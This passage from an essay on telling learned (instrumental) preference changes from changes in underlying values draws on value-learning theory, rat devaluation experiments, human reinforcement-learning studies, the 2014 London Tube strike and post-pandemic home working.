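Watching the person in more environments may not help, because someone who always does the opposite of what she values can do so in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These "normative assumptions" concern what counts as approximately rational or which values are likely. The two researchers infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree when they judge each other's preferences.

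This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming. The result rules out a value learner that starts with only a preference for simplicity, but not one that assumes people usually choose what they think is better. Even with sensible assumptions, though, a short record of choices can fit several explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

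### Choices with guaranteed facts

In both explanations A and B, the commuter chooses the trip she judges better, and the explanations differ only in p and w. An observer can learn about w by offering her a choice that doesn't depend on p. Suppose a transport company offers two new trips and guarantees the travel time and crowding of each. X takes 42 minutes with crowding of 1, and Y takes 30 minutes with crowding of 3.

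| | X | Y | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: w is still 5 | −42 − 5 = −47 | −30 − 15 = −45 | Y |
| B: w has risen to 8 | −42 − 8 = −50 | −30 − 24 = −54 | X |

She chooses X whenever w is above 6. She is indifferent when X takes 30 + 2w minutes, which is 40 minutes if w is 5 and 46 if w is 8. The observer can therefore measure w more precisely by varying the length of X.

Choosing X after the strike shows that w is high, but not that it rose. A commuter whose w had always been 7 would also have taken the train when she thought the bus took 45 minutes, and would also choose X after the strike. So the observer needs the commuter's answer to the same question from before the disruption, or other evidence of what w was then.

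The guarantee must also cover everything else the commuter cares about that might differ between the trips. After an epidemic, for example, she may avoid crowded vehicles because she now thinks they could make her ill. If the company guarantees only the length and crowding of each trip, she will choose X and appear to have a new dislike of crowds, although her terminal values have not changed. The company would also have to guarantee equal safety, and she would have to believe it. Even then, her choices could not rule out the counterpart to A in which utilities depend on the bus's true speed, because it matches A on every act. An observer can dismiss it only by assuming that she cares about the bus's speed only as it affects her own trip.

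### Known beliefs

Choices determine the products P(s) × u(x, s), up to a common scale, so an observer who knows P can divide by it to recover the utilities up to that scale. The commuter takes the bus when 7p + 2w is greater than 15. If the observer knows that p is still 0.1 after the strike, w must be above 7.15, and the commuter's learning about the bus's speed cannot explain the switch. If p is 0.9, w only has to be above 4.35, so learning alone can explain the switch, though w may have risen too.

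The simplest way to find out what someone believes is to ask her, as some surveys do, but decision theorists have looked for methods that rely less on her word. Karni and Schmeidler's approach uses lotteries over pairs of states and prizes, with stated probabilities, so that her own beliefs play no part. She might have to say whether she prefers a 70 percent chance of "the operation has succeeded and I have $50" to another such lottery. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that this approach yields a unique probability, while the 1983 system of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, does not guarantee one. But nobody can offer a husband a real choice between his wife living and dying, so Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

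Tsakas tries to stay with real bets by changing what the bet is about. Suppose the paralysed man may enter a drug trial with an even chance of getting a placebo. His wife bets on whether he got the placebo, once on the condition that he recovers and once on the condition that he doesn't. Given his health, she should have no stake in which pill he took, so these bets reveal her beliefs. Say they imply a 25 percent chance of placebo if he recovers and 56.25 percent if he doesn't. The overall chance of placebo is 50 percent, so her overall probability r that he recovers must satisfy

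0.25 × r + 0.5625 × (1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.2. Her probability of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1, which is her original belief, because a placebo does nothing. This is ingenious and often practical, but it replaces one untestable assumption with another. The analyst no longer has to assume that she doesn't care whether he recovers, which is absurd, only that she doesn't care about the pill once his health is settled.

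### When uncertainty helps

Uncertainty can make a person's values easier to infer if the observer knows the probabilities she faces. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. The doctor minimizes her expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the probability at which she starts treating patients reveals c. If it were always obvious whether a patient was having a heart attack, all doctors would act alike, and no number of decisions would reveal c.

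To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing, Laidlaw and Russell show that it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. With ε and δ both at 0.05 and probabilities spread evenly between zero and one, so that d is 1, this comes to 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it is 738.

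The commuter could reveal w in much the same way. Suppose she knows that the bus takes 45 minutes, and a display at the station shows the chance q that today's train will take 20 minutes longer than usual. She takes the bus when 20q is greater than 15 − 2w. If she switches at q = 0.25, w is 5, and if she switches at q = 0.15, w is 6. If the display only ever showed 0 or 100 percent, her choices would be the same for any w below 7.5. A choice between X and Y reveals something about w even without uncertainty because each option is better in one respect, whereas Laidlaw and Russell's cases without uncertainty have an obviously correct answer.

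Their result requires that both the observer and the decision maker know the probabilities, and that the decision maker minimise expected loss. Under further conditions, they extend it to decision makers who ignore some of the available information, though an observer who doesn't know which information they ignore may need to see many more decisions. Mistaken beliefs are a more serious problem in the commuter's case. If w is 5 and she thinks delays are twice as likely as the display shows, she will switch when the display shows 12.5 percent. An observer who assumes that she trusts the display will calculate w as 6.25 and may report that she has come to mind crowds more.

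### Correcting the new belief

An observer can also try to undo the learning. Suppose the commuter timed her rides on special buses that ran only during the strike, and the company now tells her that the ordinary bus takes 45 minutes. Under explanation A, she returns to the train, because it comes out at −50 and the bus at −55. Under explanation B, she stays on the bus, at −61 against −62 for the train, because her reason for taking it never depended on the 38 minutes.

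This reversal test also has a threshold, because with the bus at 45 minutes she keeps taking it only if w is above 7.5. Someone whose w rose from 5 to 7 would return to the train even though her values had changed. We can learn more by combining the test with the choice between X and Y, provided that w was 5 before the strike.

| | Returns to the train | Stays on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses Y | w is below 6, so she switched because of what she learned | no value of w fits |
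| Chooses X | w is between 6 and 7.5, so she learned something and also minds crowds more | w is above 7.5, which explains the switch without any learning |

If no value of w fits, something outside the two explanations is affecting her choices. She may be taking the bus out of habit, or she may not believe the correction. She may also have learned to read on the bus. That revision would be instrumental, but correcting her belief about the time wouldn't undo it. So staying on the bus is weaker evidence of an intrinsic revision than it first seems, unless she also chooses X.

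Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choice frequencies under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. A single correction is not enough, because once a person knows the state, all her utilities carry the same factor a(s), which drops out of every comparison. Tsakas considers Lu's method promising but notes that it needs many observations.

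### A disruption as a second environment

Cao and colleagues also show that observing people with the same reward function in two environments, with different discount factors or different transition probabilities, can be enough to recover that function. If the environments differ enough, the data determine the reward function except for an added constant, which never affects behaviour. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formulates this condition, the environments do not differ enough when adding one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same altered reward function.

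A strike changes what the commuter's actions lead to, and the observer can watch her on both sides of it, but it can serve as the theorem's second environment only if her reward function stayed the same. Whether her terminal values stayed the same is what the observer wants to know, so assuming it is circular if the only data are her daily choices between train and bus. She switched because 7p + 2w rose above 15. An observer who assumes that either p or w stayed fixed will conclude that the other rose.

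An observer can test whether two environments share a reward function if the data contain more restrictions than unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, two environments supply 40 independent numbers. A shared reward function has 30 unknowns, or 29 if we ignore the added constant, so if the environments differ enough, 11 restrictions are left over for the test. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since under it a reward function consistent with both sets of behaviour is either identified or does not exist. If the observer allows for a different reward function in each environment, there are 60 unknowns and no restrictions are left over.

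For the commuter, the choice between X and Y can provide the extra restriction. If she chose Y before the strike and X afterwards, no single value of w fits both choices. If she chose Y both times, a fixed w below 6 fits, and p must now be above about 43 percent to explain why she takes the bus. But w could still have risen from 5 to 5.9 without changing any of these choices.

A failure to fit doesn't show that her values changed, because the theorem also assumes that she knows how her environment works. Suppose w was 5 throughout and she discovered that the bus takes 38 minutes. An observer who assumes that she always knew this will infer from her old train rides that w was below 4 and from her new bus rides that it is above 4. No fixed w fits, so the observer wrongly infers an intrinsic revision. Letting p vary as well would avoid the mistake, but the observer would then need more data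 to determine p.

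## Laboratory experiments in which the cause of the change is known

In a laboratory, experimenters can make an outcome less attractive without changing how to get it, or change what leads to the outcome without changing the outcome itself. They can then see whether the two changes affect behaviour differently. During a strike, nobody controls whether the commuter learns something about the bus or comes to dislike crowds more. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from rats that press levers for food, and some newer experiments have people play simple games for money.

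### Making a food unpleasant

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of an outcome after an animal has learned to work for it. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published two such experiments in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group.

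To create such an aversion, the experimenter lets a rat eat the food and then makes the rat ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Over several pairings, the rats ate less and less of the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that they also pressed the lever less when they next had the chance. Illness alone can't explain the drop, because the control rats had been ill too.

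The result depends on the lever producing no food during this test. If pressing still produced food, a rat could press, taste something nasty and stop, without remembering what the lever used to produce. With no food coming, it will press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that this lever produces that food and that the food is now unpleasant. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as often as rats without one while no pellets came, and pressed less only once pellets arrived.

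Psychologists usually attribute that kind of persistence to habit, and the amount of training affects it. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained groups of 11, 11 and 10 rats for 2, 8 and 16 days respectively, then devalued a food by letting the rats fill up on it. Only the rats with 8 days of training were sensitive to the devaluation.

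In more recent designs, each rat often receives both treatments. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, published in 2025, rats worked for food pellets and a sweet solution. Over five two-day cycles, each rat received lithium chloride after one food and a harmless saline injection after the other. A general loss of appetite would reduce work for both foods, so a drop in work for only one shows that that food's value to the rat has changed.

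### Tasting the food again

The rat may have learned only that sucrose is followed by illness. It would then still value everything it valued before, including not being ill, and the revision would be instrumental, even though it is natural to call it a change in how much the rat values the food. The same doubt arose about Dietrich and List's gallstone patient.

Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991. If sucrose becomes a signal for illness, one effective pairing of the two should be enough to make a rat press the lever less. They proposed instead that the pairing leaves a hidden association between sucrose and illness, and that the rat discovers sucrose is now unpleasant only when it tastes it again. They called this discovery incentive learning.

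Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and were then injected with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. Some rats tasted sucrose again before the test. According to Balleine and colleagues' summary of several experiments, only the rats that had tasted sucrose again after it was paired with the injection pressed less.

Robert Rescorla soon reported evidence against this. His rats earned food pellets with one action and a sucrose solution with another. After a single pairing of one outcome with illness, they immediately worked less for it, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's did not. Panel pushing had always declined at once after the pairing, so perhaps rats immediately reduce an action close to the food but must taste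 the food again before they reduce an earlier one.

To test this, they trained rats on a sequence of a starting action and a finishing action. Half of the rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. The reward was a 20 percent sucrose solution. Each of the two experiments used 16 rats in groups of eight. Before the test, the groups in an experiment worked at similar rates: 5.8 starting actions and 6.9 finishing actions a minute against 5.5 and 6.5 in one experiment, and 4.6 and 5.7 against 4.3 and 5.2 in the other. The test, again without food, gave these results:

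| Comparison | Starting action | Finishing action |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium chloride at once, against six hours later | no reliable difference | fewer when given at once |
| Lithium chloride for all, then sucrose again, against water | fewer after sucrose | no reliable difference |

Each group had eight rats, so "no reliable difference" is weak evidence that there was none. But in both experiments the treatment's effects on the two actions differed by a statistically significant amount, which supports the explanation. Once the sequence produced sucrose again, the rats with an aversion cut back on both actions.

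Changes in hunger and thirst affect behaviour with a similar delay. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to earn pellets with one action and a sucrose solution with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Hunger and thirst are a poor model of a lasting change in values because they are temporary, but they show that an animal's reaction to an outcome can change well before its behaviour to get that outcome does.

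If people are like these rats, some intrinsic revisions will look like learning. Suppose the commuter's dislike of crowds rises during the strike, but she returns to the train because she remembers it as bearable. The train is exactly as crowded as she expected, but after one ride she switches to the bus for good. An observer would probably conclude that she learned something about the train that morning, when only her reaction to it was new. Extending the rat results to commuting is speculative, but the timing of a switch is clearly not a safe guide to its cause.

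### Whether the rat has learned a fact

The lever results count against the simplest version of the factual explanation. A rat that knew sucrose leads to illness already had a reason to press less, but it kept pressing until it had tasted sucrose again. That fits a change in the rat's taste for sucrose better than a new belief about its consequences. The results for the finishing action are more ambiguous because it declined at once, as the signalling account predicts. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of a lever or chain next to the food normally excites the rat to act, and that pairing the food with illness removes this excitement. They also consider the simpler possibility that both actions depend on one kind of memory of the sucrose, but the finishing action is tied to the sucrose's most noticeable features, which illness affects first.

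Someone could still say that the rat has always wanted pleasant tastes and learned from the extra taste that sucrose no longer provides one. The commuter's new dislike of crowds was redescribed in the same way, as a discovery about how stressful they are. The experimenter knows exactly what she did to the rat, but that doesn't tell her whether to count sucrose or pleasant tastes as what the rat values for its own sake.

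Correcting a person's belief can help show whether a preference change is intrinsic or instrumental, as it did with the commuter. A man might catch a stomach bug on the evening he eats oysters. If oysters still disgust him after he accepts that the ones he ate were safe, his aversion no longer depends on a belief about what oysters do. This test can't be used in the rat experiments that the method came from, because a rat can't be told that an injection made it ill.

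### Making the action unnecessary

An experimenter can also leave the food as it is and remove the reason for pressing. This is contingency degradation. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

Suppose each press of a lever produces a pellet with probability 0.05 and no pellets come without a press. Then ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers a free pellet with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to roughly zero. The pellets are as good as before, and pressing still produces them as often, but the rat no longer gains anything by pressing. A rat that presses only for the food should stop. This change in behavior is the animal counterpart of explanation A.

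*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* uses these probabilities and applies both kinds of manipulation to the same rats, which makes it possible to check whether a rat that responds to one change also responds to the other. For devaluation, each rat had an hour of unlimited grain or chocolate pellets, then five minutes with both levers and no food.

Free food also fills the animal up, so a rat that presses less might have noticed that pressing is pointless, or it might just be less hungry. If it is less hungry, the manipulation has changed how much the rat values the food as well as how it can get it. *Controlling one's world*, an experiment on primates working for juice, addressed this by comparing two kinds of session. In one, the free juice was the same as the juice the animal could earn, which made working pointless. In the other, the free juice was a different kind,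 which was also filling but left the animal a reason to work. Only a larger drop in work in the first kind of session shows that the animal is responding to the lost connection between working and getting juice.

Both manipulations can end with a rat that has stopped pressing. Someone who came into the laboratory at that point and watched the lever couldn't say whether the food had become unpleasant or free. Offering the food directly would help:

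| What the experimenter did | Pressing in the test | Eating when offered the food |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the food with illness | falls | falls |
| Gave the same food for free | falls | should stay the same, if the rat is equally hungry |

Offering the rat the food directly is like offering the commuter a choice between two guaranteed trips. Both tests need a baseline from before the change, because a rat that refuses the food today may never have liked it.

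People may continue an action after either change. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder reports that what patients did did not match what they knew about whether an action mattered. So if someone carries on after a disruption, an observer cannot conclude that she has learned nothing.

### Changing rewards or transitions in people

With people, experimenters can build longer routes and change any part of them. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared a change in the reward at a state with a change in which state follows which. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated adapting to either change as a sign of the same ability, planning with a mental model of the world.

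The version of the task in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) has convenient numbers. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which pays $10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which pays $1. Once participants have learned this, they see only the later part of each route, with one of two changes:

- In reward revaluation, the payments swap places, so state 5 pays $1 and state 6 pays $10.
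- In transition revaluation, the connections swap places, so state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5.

Either way, someone who begins in state 1 will now get $1, and someone who begins in state 2 will get $10. The participants then say which of these two starting states they prefer, without having seen either since the change. Three kinds of learner give different answers:

- A model-free learner stores only a total value for each state. Neither change updates the totals for states 1 and 2, because she hasn't been back there.
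- A model-based learner stores the payment in each state and the connections between neighbouring states, and works out the total when she has to choose. She gets both changes right.
- A learner with a successor representation stores the payments and, for each state, a list of the states she expects to visit later. She values a state at V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all later states s′, where M is how often she expects to visit s′ and R is what it pays.

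The last of these learners expects to reach state 5 from state 1. When the payments swap, she multiplies that expectation by state 5's new $1 payment and correctly lowers her estimate of state 1's value. When the connections swap, she still expects state 1 to lead to state 5, which still pays $10, so she wrongly keeps her old estimate.

| Learner | Values of states 1 and 2 after the payments swap | Values after the connections swap |
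|---|---|---|
| Model-free | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 |
| Model-based | $1 and $10 | $1 and $10 |
| Successor representation | $1 and $10 | $10 and $1 |

Momennejad and colleagues analysed data from 58 people in their first experiment, each of whom played 20 games: eight with a reward change, eight with a transition change and four with no change. People watched sequences of pictures and rated their preference between the starting pictures on a scale. Their ratings moved further after a reward change than after a transition change, by about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference between the two. Ratings still moved much more after a transition change than in games with no change, and people took longer to answer.

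In the second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. Of 115 people recruited online, 88 learned the task well enough to be included. Their odds of switching to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. Another condition, policy revaluation, put a large reward in a room that people previously had little reason to enter. This changes only a reward, but a learner who stores expected visits will have stored very few to that room, so the new reward barely affects her choices. People did about as badly here as after a transition change, which counts against the idea that they were planning with a full model and were just slower to learn connections than rewards.

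No pure learner fits these results, because people partly adjusted to new transitions. Momennejad and colleagues therefore combined the successor representation with model-based planning, and this mixture fitted the pattern in both experiments. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* offers another possible explanation. Its simulations reproduce the partial adjustment with a single learner that uses a probabilistic successor representation and doesn't need to replay past experience.

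A much larger study has since replicated the main difference but not the result for policy revaluation. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants played for drinks in a virtual bar or for cash in a virtual apartment, with ten states on the way. Their odds of switching correctly were about 25 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. This gap was smaller in the bar than in the apartment for both groups of drinkers, and it did not clearly differ between the groups.

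After policy revaluation, these participants did about as well as after an ordinary reward change, which a standard successor representation doesn't predict. Musial and colleagues think people may have stored a map that gives every path equal weight, perhaps because the game began by making them try each path once. With such a map, people could adapt to a new reward anywhere but would still miss a change in connections. The rival explanation, which the castle experiment seemed to rule out, is that people plan but learn connections more slowly than payments.

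The equal-weight map fitted the choices somewhat better, and people answered faster after a transition change than after a reward change, which is odd if they were planning. (In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, people answered more slowly after a transition change.) But the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out the slow planner, and they didn't preregister the equal-weight map as a hypothesis. They suggest giving participants more practice with the new connections, which should help a planner but not someone who relies on a stored map. There is good evidence that people adapt more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions in games like these, but the reason is not yet clear.

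### Reading the change from the choice

In the castle experiment, a switch would be only weak evidence that the rewards had changed. The odds of switching were 2.2 times as high after a reward change, so one person's switch can multiply the odds in favour of a reward change by at most 2.2. An observer who initially thought the two changes equally likely could therefore be at most 69 percent confident that the rewards had changed. A switch could be far more informative in Musial and colleagues' game, though the two ratios come from different statistical models and are only roughly comparable. In both experiments, the observer would need to know which changes were possible and how people respond to each in that task, and she usually knows neither after a real disruption.

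When state 6 starts paying $10, participants learn where the money is, but they want money just as much as before. So in Savage's terms, with dollars as the consequences, reward revaluation and transition revaluation are both instrumental revisions. A value learner that attaches rewards to states would still record the payment swap as a change in the person's reward function, which is the "got to work by bus" mistake again.

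The human experiments show that people store and update two kinds of belief differently, but they include nothing like explanation B. To get closer to it, an experimenter would have to change how much people want the reward itself, for example by letting them fill up on a snack before they choose between routes to more of it.

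## Lasting changes of behaviour after strikes and lockdowns

After a two-day strike closed much of the London Underground in February 2014, some commuters did not return to their old routes. No experimenter controlled what they learned, but the Underground map partly makes up for this because it distorts distances more in some areas than in others. If commuters switched because they had learned something, switching should be more common where the map was most misleading. The much larger move to home working after the COVID-19 lockdowns is harder to interpret because there is no comparable measure of people's earlier mistakes.

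### Who changed route after the strike

The strike disrupted travel on 5 and 6 February and closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. In their 2015 working paper, Larcom and colleagues tracked individual travellers by their Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards Londoners used for about 80 percent of journeys. They had data on where and when each card entered and left the network between 19 January and 15 February. They kept only cards whose owners travelled in the morning rush on every non-strike working day and on at least one strike day, which left 18,113 commuters. The article published in 2017 seems to use a larger sample. Ormerod, in *Mind the gap*, puts it at nearly 100,000 commuters, so the article's estimates may differ from the working paper's.

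Before the strike, these commuters made their usual journey, meaning their most common pair of stations, on about 84 percent of mornings. The working paper compares how this share changed for commuters the strike affected and for those it didn't:

effect = (after − before, affected) − (after − before, unaffected)

If "affected" commuters are those who changed their usual journey during the strike, the share fell by 6.8 percentage points among them and by 1.1 points among the rest, so the effect is −5.7 points.

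The well-known 5 percent figure comes from a narrower group of 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. Larcom and colleagues checked whether these commuters made a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data.

| Definition of "affected" | Extra switching compared with unaffected commuters |
|---|---|
| Departed from the usual journey during the strike | 5.4 points |
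| Usually used a station that closed | 2.6 points |
| Travel time changed by a factor of at least 1.2, 1.5 or 2 | 1.2, 1.9 or 2.8 points |

A University of Cambridge press release reports that about one in 20 affected commuters kept their new route. Strictly, switching was 5.4 percentage points more common among affected commuters than among unaffected ones.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest estimate because the other definitions wrongly count some affected people as unaffected. Someone whose connecting station closed, for example, had to find another route even if the stations at both ends stayed open. But the preferred definition sorts people by what they did during the strike, and people with a good alternative nearby are more likely to depart from their usual journey both during a strike and afterwards. Sorting people by whether their stations closed gives a cleaner comparison,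 so the true figure may lie between 2.6 and 5.4 points. The data also end six working days after the strike, which is a short period for judging whether the change lasted.

### Whether the strike paid for itself

Affected commuters lost an average of 4.5 minutes per trip during the strike. Afterwards, their journey times fell by about 1 percent relative to those of unaffected commuters, or 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute trip. The working paper assumes that one affected commuter in 20 found a better route and would use it for four years. With future savings discounted at 4 percent a year, the strike saved commuters more time than they lost if each of these people gained at least 37 seconds a day. The average gain across all affected commuters was 40 seconds a day, including the 19 in 20 assumed to have found no better route.

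A rough calculation suggests that 37 seconds is a cautious threshold. Each affected commuter lost 18 minutes over two days of round trips, so each person who found a better route has to save six hours to make up for 20 such losses. Spread over about 1,000 working days, this is around 22 seconds a day.

The estimated gain is less certain. Under the preferred definition, unaffected commuters' trips became 0.7 percent slower after the strike, which accounts for more than half of the 1.2 percent difference between the groups. Affected commuters' trips became only about 10 seconds faster. If something other than the strike slowed everyone down, the comparison is still right, but if it slowed only the unaffected group, the benefit is overstated. The calculation may also miss some people's gains, because the cards don't record how crowded a train was or how pleasant the walk from the station to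 work was.

### Where the map was misleading

The Underground map shows how lines connect but not how far apart stations are. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. *Harry Beck's Tube Map Causes Travel Confusion* (Holdsworth, 2011) reports a study by Zhan Guo of New York University, which found that the map influenced route choice almost twice as much as actual travel time did. Many passengers therefore probably had mistaken beliefs that a few days of exploring could correct.

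Larcom and colleagues measured how misleading the map is around each station. They listed the other stations within two kilometres, calculated the correlation between their true distances and their distances on the map, and subtracted it from one. The resulting distortion score is zero where the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated. They then tested whether the strike's effect was larger where the score was higher. In one of their comparisons, based on station closures, affected commuters were about one percentage point less likely to return to their home station for each 0.1 increase in the score around it.

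If people change their behaviour after a disruption because they learned something, those who were badly informed beforehand should change more. A new dislike of crowds would not obviously produce this pattern, unless badly informed people also differ in some other relevant way. Researchers can use this comparison to look for learning whenever they can measure how good people's information was before the disruption.

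The results support the learning explanation, though not uniformly. Nine of the 12 versions of the test give estimates in the expected direction, and six of those estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The estimates are significant in all four versions based on station closures, but in the versions that define "affected" by travel time, distortion around the exit station made no clear difference. A possible confound is that distortion generally increases with distance from central London, and suburban commuters may have responded differently because they have longer trips or different alternatives.

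Two other patterns also fit the idea that people learned by discovering particular routes. Closing someone's usual entry station changed where she entered after the strike but had no clear effect on where she exited, and closing her usual exit station did the reverse. Among people with unusual travel times during the strike, those who had faster trips were more likely to change.

Commuters on slower lines also seem to have been more likely to switch. Average speeds ranged from 15 km/h on the Hammersmith & City line to 47 km/h on the Waterloo & City line. The working paper treats speed as something passengers learn by trying other lines. All five estimates have the expected sign, but only two are significant at the 5 percent level. This is weaker evidence for learning than the map results, because someone who had grown to dislike long trips more would also have a reason to leave a slow line.

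### Search costs, habit and changed tastes

Commuters could have explored other routes before the strike, so why hadn't they? One possibility is that trying a new route was too much trouble. In the economist Martin Weitzman's theory of search, a person should try the most promising untested option as long as the trial costs less than

Σ P(x) × (x − z), summed over all values x greater than z

Here z is the value of her current route and P(x) is the chance that the new one is worth x. Worse outcomes don't count because she can always go back.

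Larcom and colleagues use the average saving of 40 seconds a day to estimate that a trial was worth about £380 to a typical commuter. (They describe the net income of £26,176 as monthly, but the calculation gives £380 only if it is yearly.) They conclude that people experiment too little, since a day's trial surely costs less than £380.

The £380 is probably too high. Four years of 40-second savings add up to less than 12 hours, so £380 works out at over £30 an hour, while the income figure implies net pay of about £13 an hour for a 38-hour week. At that rate a trial would be worth around £150. This still seems a lot for one morning's inconvenience, but a commuter who wrongly expected the alternatives to be poor would have seen little reason to try them. The working paper's abstract calls search costs an unlikely explanation, while the abstract of the published article by Larcom and colleagues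 says only that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

The dispute over search costs concerns only why people had not found better routes earlier, so it matters little for telling instrumental from intrinsic revision. Habit is a more direct alternative to learning as an explanation. Larcom and colleagues think two days is too short for a new habit to form. They also describe a commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf who tried a different starting station during the strike, alternated between the two routes afterwards and then settled on the new one. That looks more like comparison than habit, although it is only one person. The strike may also have broken an old habit and made people reconsider their journey. But if they only reconsidered it using the same distorted map, it isn't clear why the distortion would make them more likely to change.

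A change in taste is harder to rule out. A commuter quoted in the working paper found the walk from Liverpool Street "a refreshing change from the horrors of the Circle Line" and thought he might switch permanently. He may have discovered that walking was a good way to avoid stress he had always disliked, or a break from the Circle Line may have made him less willing to put up with it. The map results suggest that learning explains part of the switching overall, but they can't show which happened to him.

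### The rise of home working

Lockdowns forced a much larger experiment in working from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, surveyed more than 30,000 Americans and projected that people would do 20 percent of full workdays from home after the pandemic, up from 5 percent before. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020) made a similar projection in a later version of their paper, with home working rising from one workday in seven to one in five. They attributed three-quarters of the increase during the pandemic to new working arrangements that would probably be permanent for many workers.

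If anything, the projections were too low. A revised version of the study by Barrero and colleagues, based on more than 250,000 survey responses collected since 2020, finds that home working had stabilised at about 25 percent of paid workdays as of 2025, 3.5 times its 2019 level.

Barrero and colleagues explain this much as Larcom and colleagues explain the strike's lasting effect. The pandemic made workers and firms try home working on a large scale, and both changed their arrangements based on what they learned. *Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) adds that because so many suppliers, customers and firms experimented at once, they learned things they could hardly have learned separately. One company working from home in 2015, for example, would have learned little about how well meetings go when everyone is at home.

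In the revised study's economic model, this experimentation can account for over 90 percent of the increase since 2019. The model also implies that returning to the old arrangements would lower workers' welfare by 2.6 percent on average. These figures make learning a plausible main cause, but they don't measure it directly. People who came to value being at home more while experimenting would also have kept working there, so attributing their behaviour to experimentation in a model doesn't by itself show that their terminal values stayed the same.

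### Several causes at once

The 2021 abstract of *Why Working from Home Will Stick* lists five reasons for the shift: better-than-expected experiences, investment in equipment and skills, less stigma, lingering worries about crowds and infection, and new technology. To see why choices alone can't separate such causes, suppose a worker measures everything in minutes:

gain from a day at home = commute saved + worth of being at home − work time lost − stigma

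Before the pandemic, a worker who stays at home for a day saves a 60-minute commute, places no special value on being at home, expects to lose 90 minutes of productive time, and would give up 20 minutes to avoid looking lazy. The day at home is worth 60 + 0 − 90 − 20 = −50 minutes to her, so she goes to the office. If she learns that she would lose only 50 productive minutes, the total rises to −10. A better desk might cut the loss to 30 minutes, which raises the total to 10, and she stays at home. The total would also be 10 if she had learned nothing and bought nothing but had come to value being at home for the day at 60 minutes.

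The sum leaves out her employer's rules because they determine whether she has a choice at all. A worker whose company has given up its office might work from home even though her preferences haven't changed.

Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, provide better evidence on several of these causes. They compared office workers in three Australian states with long lockdowns to similar workers in the other five, where lockdowns were on average 143 days shorter. They used annual interviews with 10,127 people from 2002 to 2023. In 2019 workers in the long-lockdown states did 8 percent of their hours at home, and workers in the other states did 9 percent. By 2021 the shares were 59 and 23 percent. In 2022 and 2023, after restrictions had ended, workers in the long-lockdown states still did about 10 percentage points more of their hours at home, or half a day a week.

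The lasting effect grew with the length of lockdown:

| State or territory | Extra days of lockdown | Lasting increase in share of hours worked at home |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 46 | 2.1 points, not statistically significant |
| New South Wales | 90 | 8.9 points |
| Victoria | 206 | 12.3 points |

All the states went through a six-week national lockdown, which should have been long enough for an office worker to learn roughly how much she could get done at home. If that were all people needed to learn, the extra months would have made little difference. Some things may take longer to learn, particularly for managers, but the pattern suggests that other causes were also building up, and Ketter and colleagues found signs of several.

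| Possible cause | Evidence | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Better-than-expected experience | US survey answers | beliefs about means |
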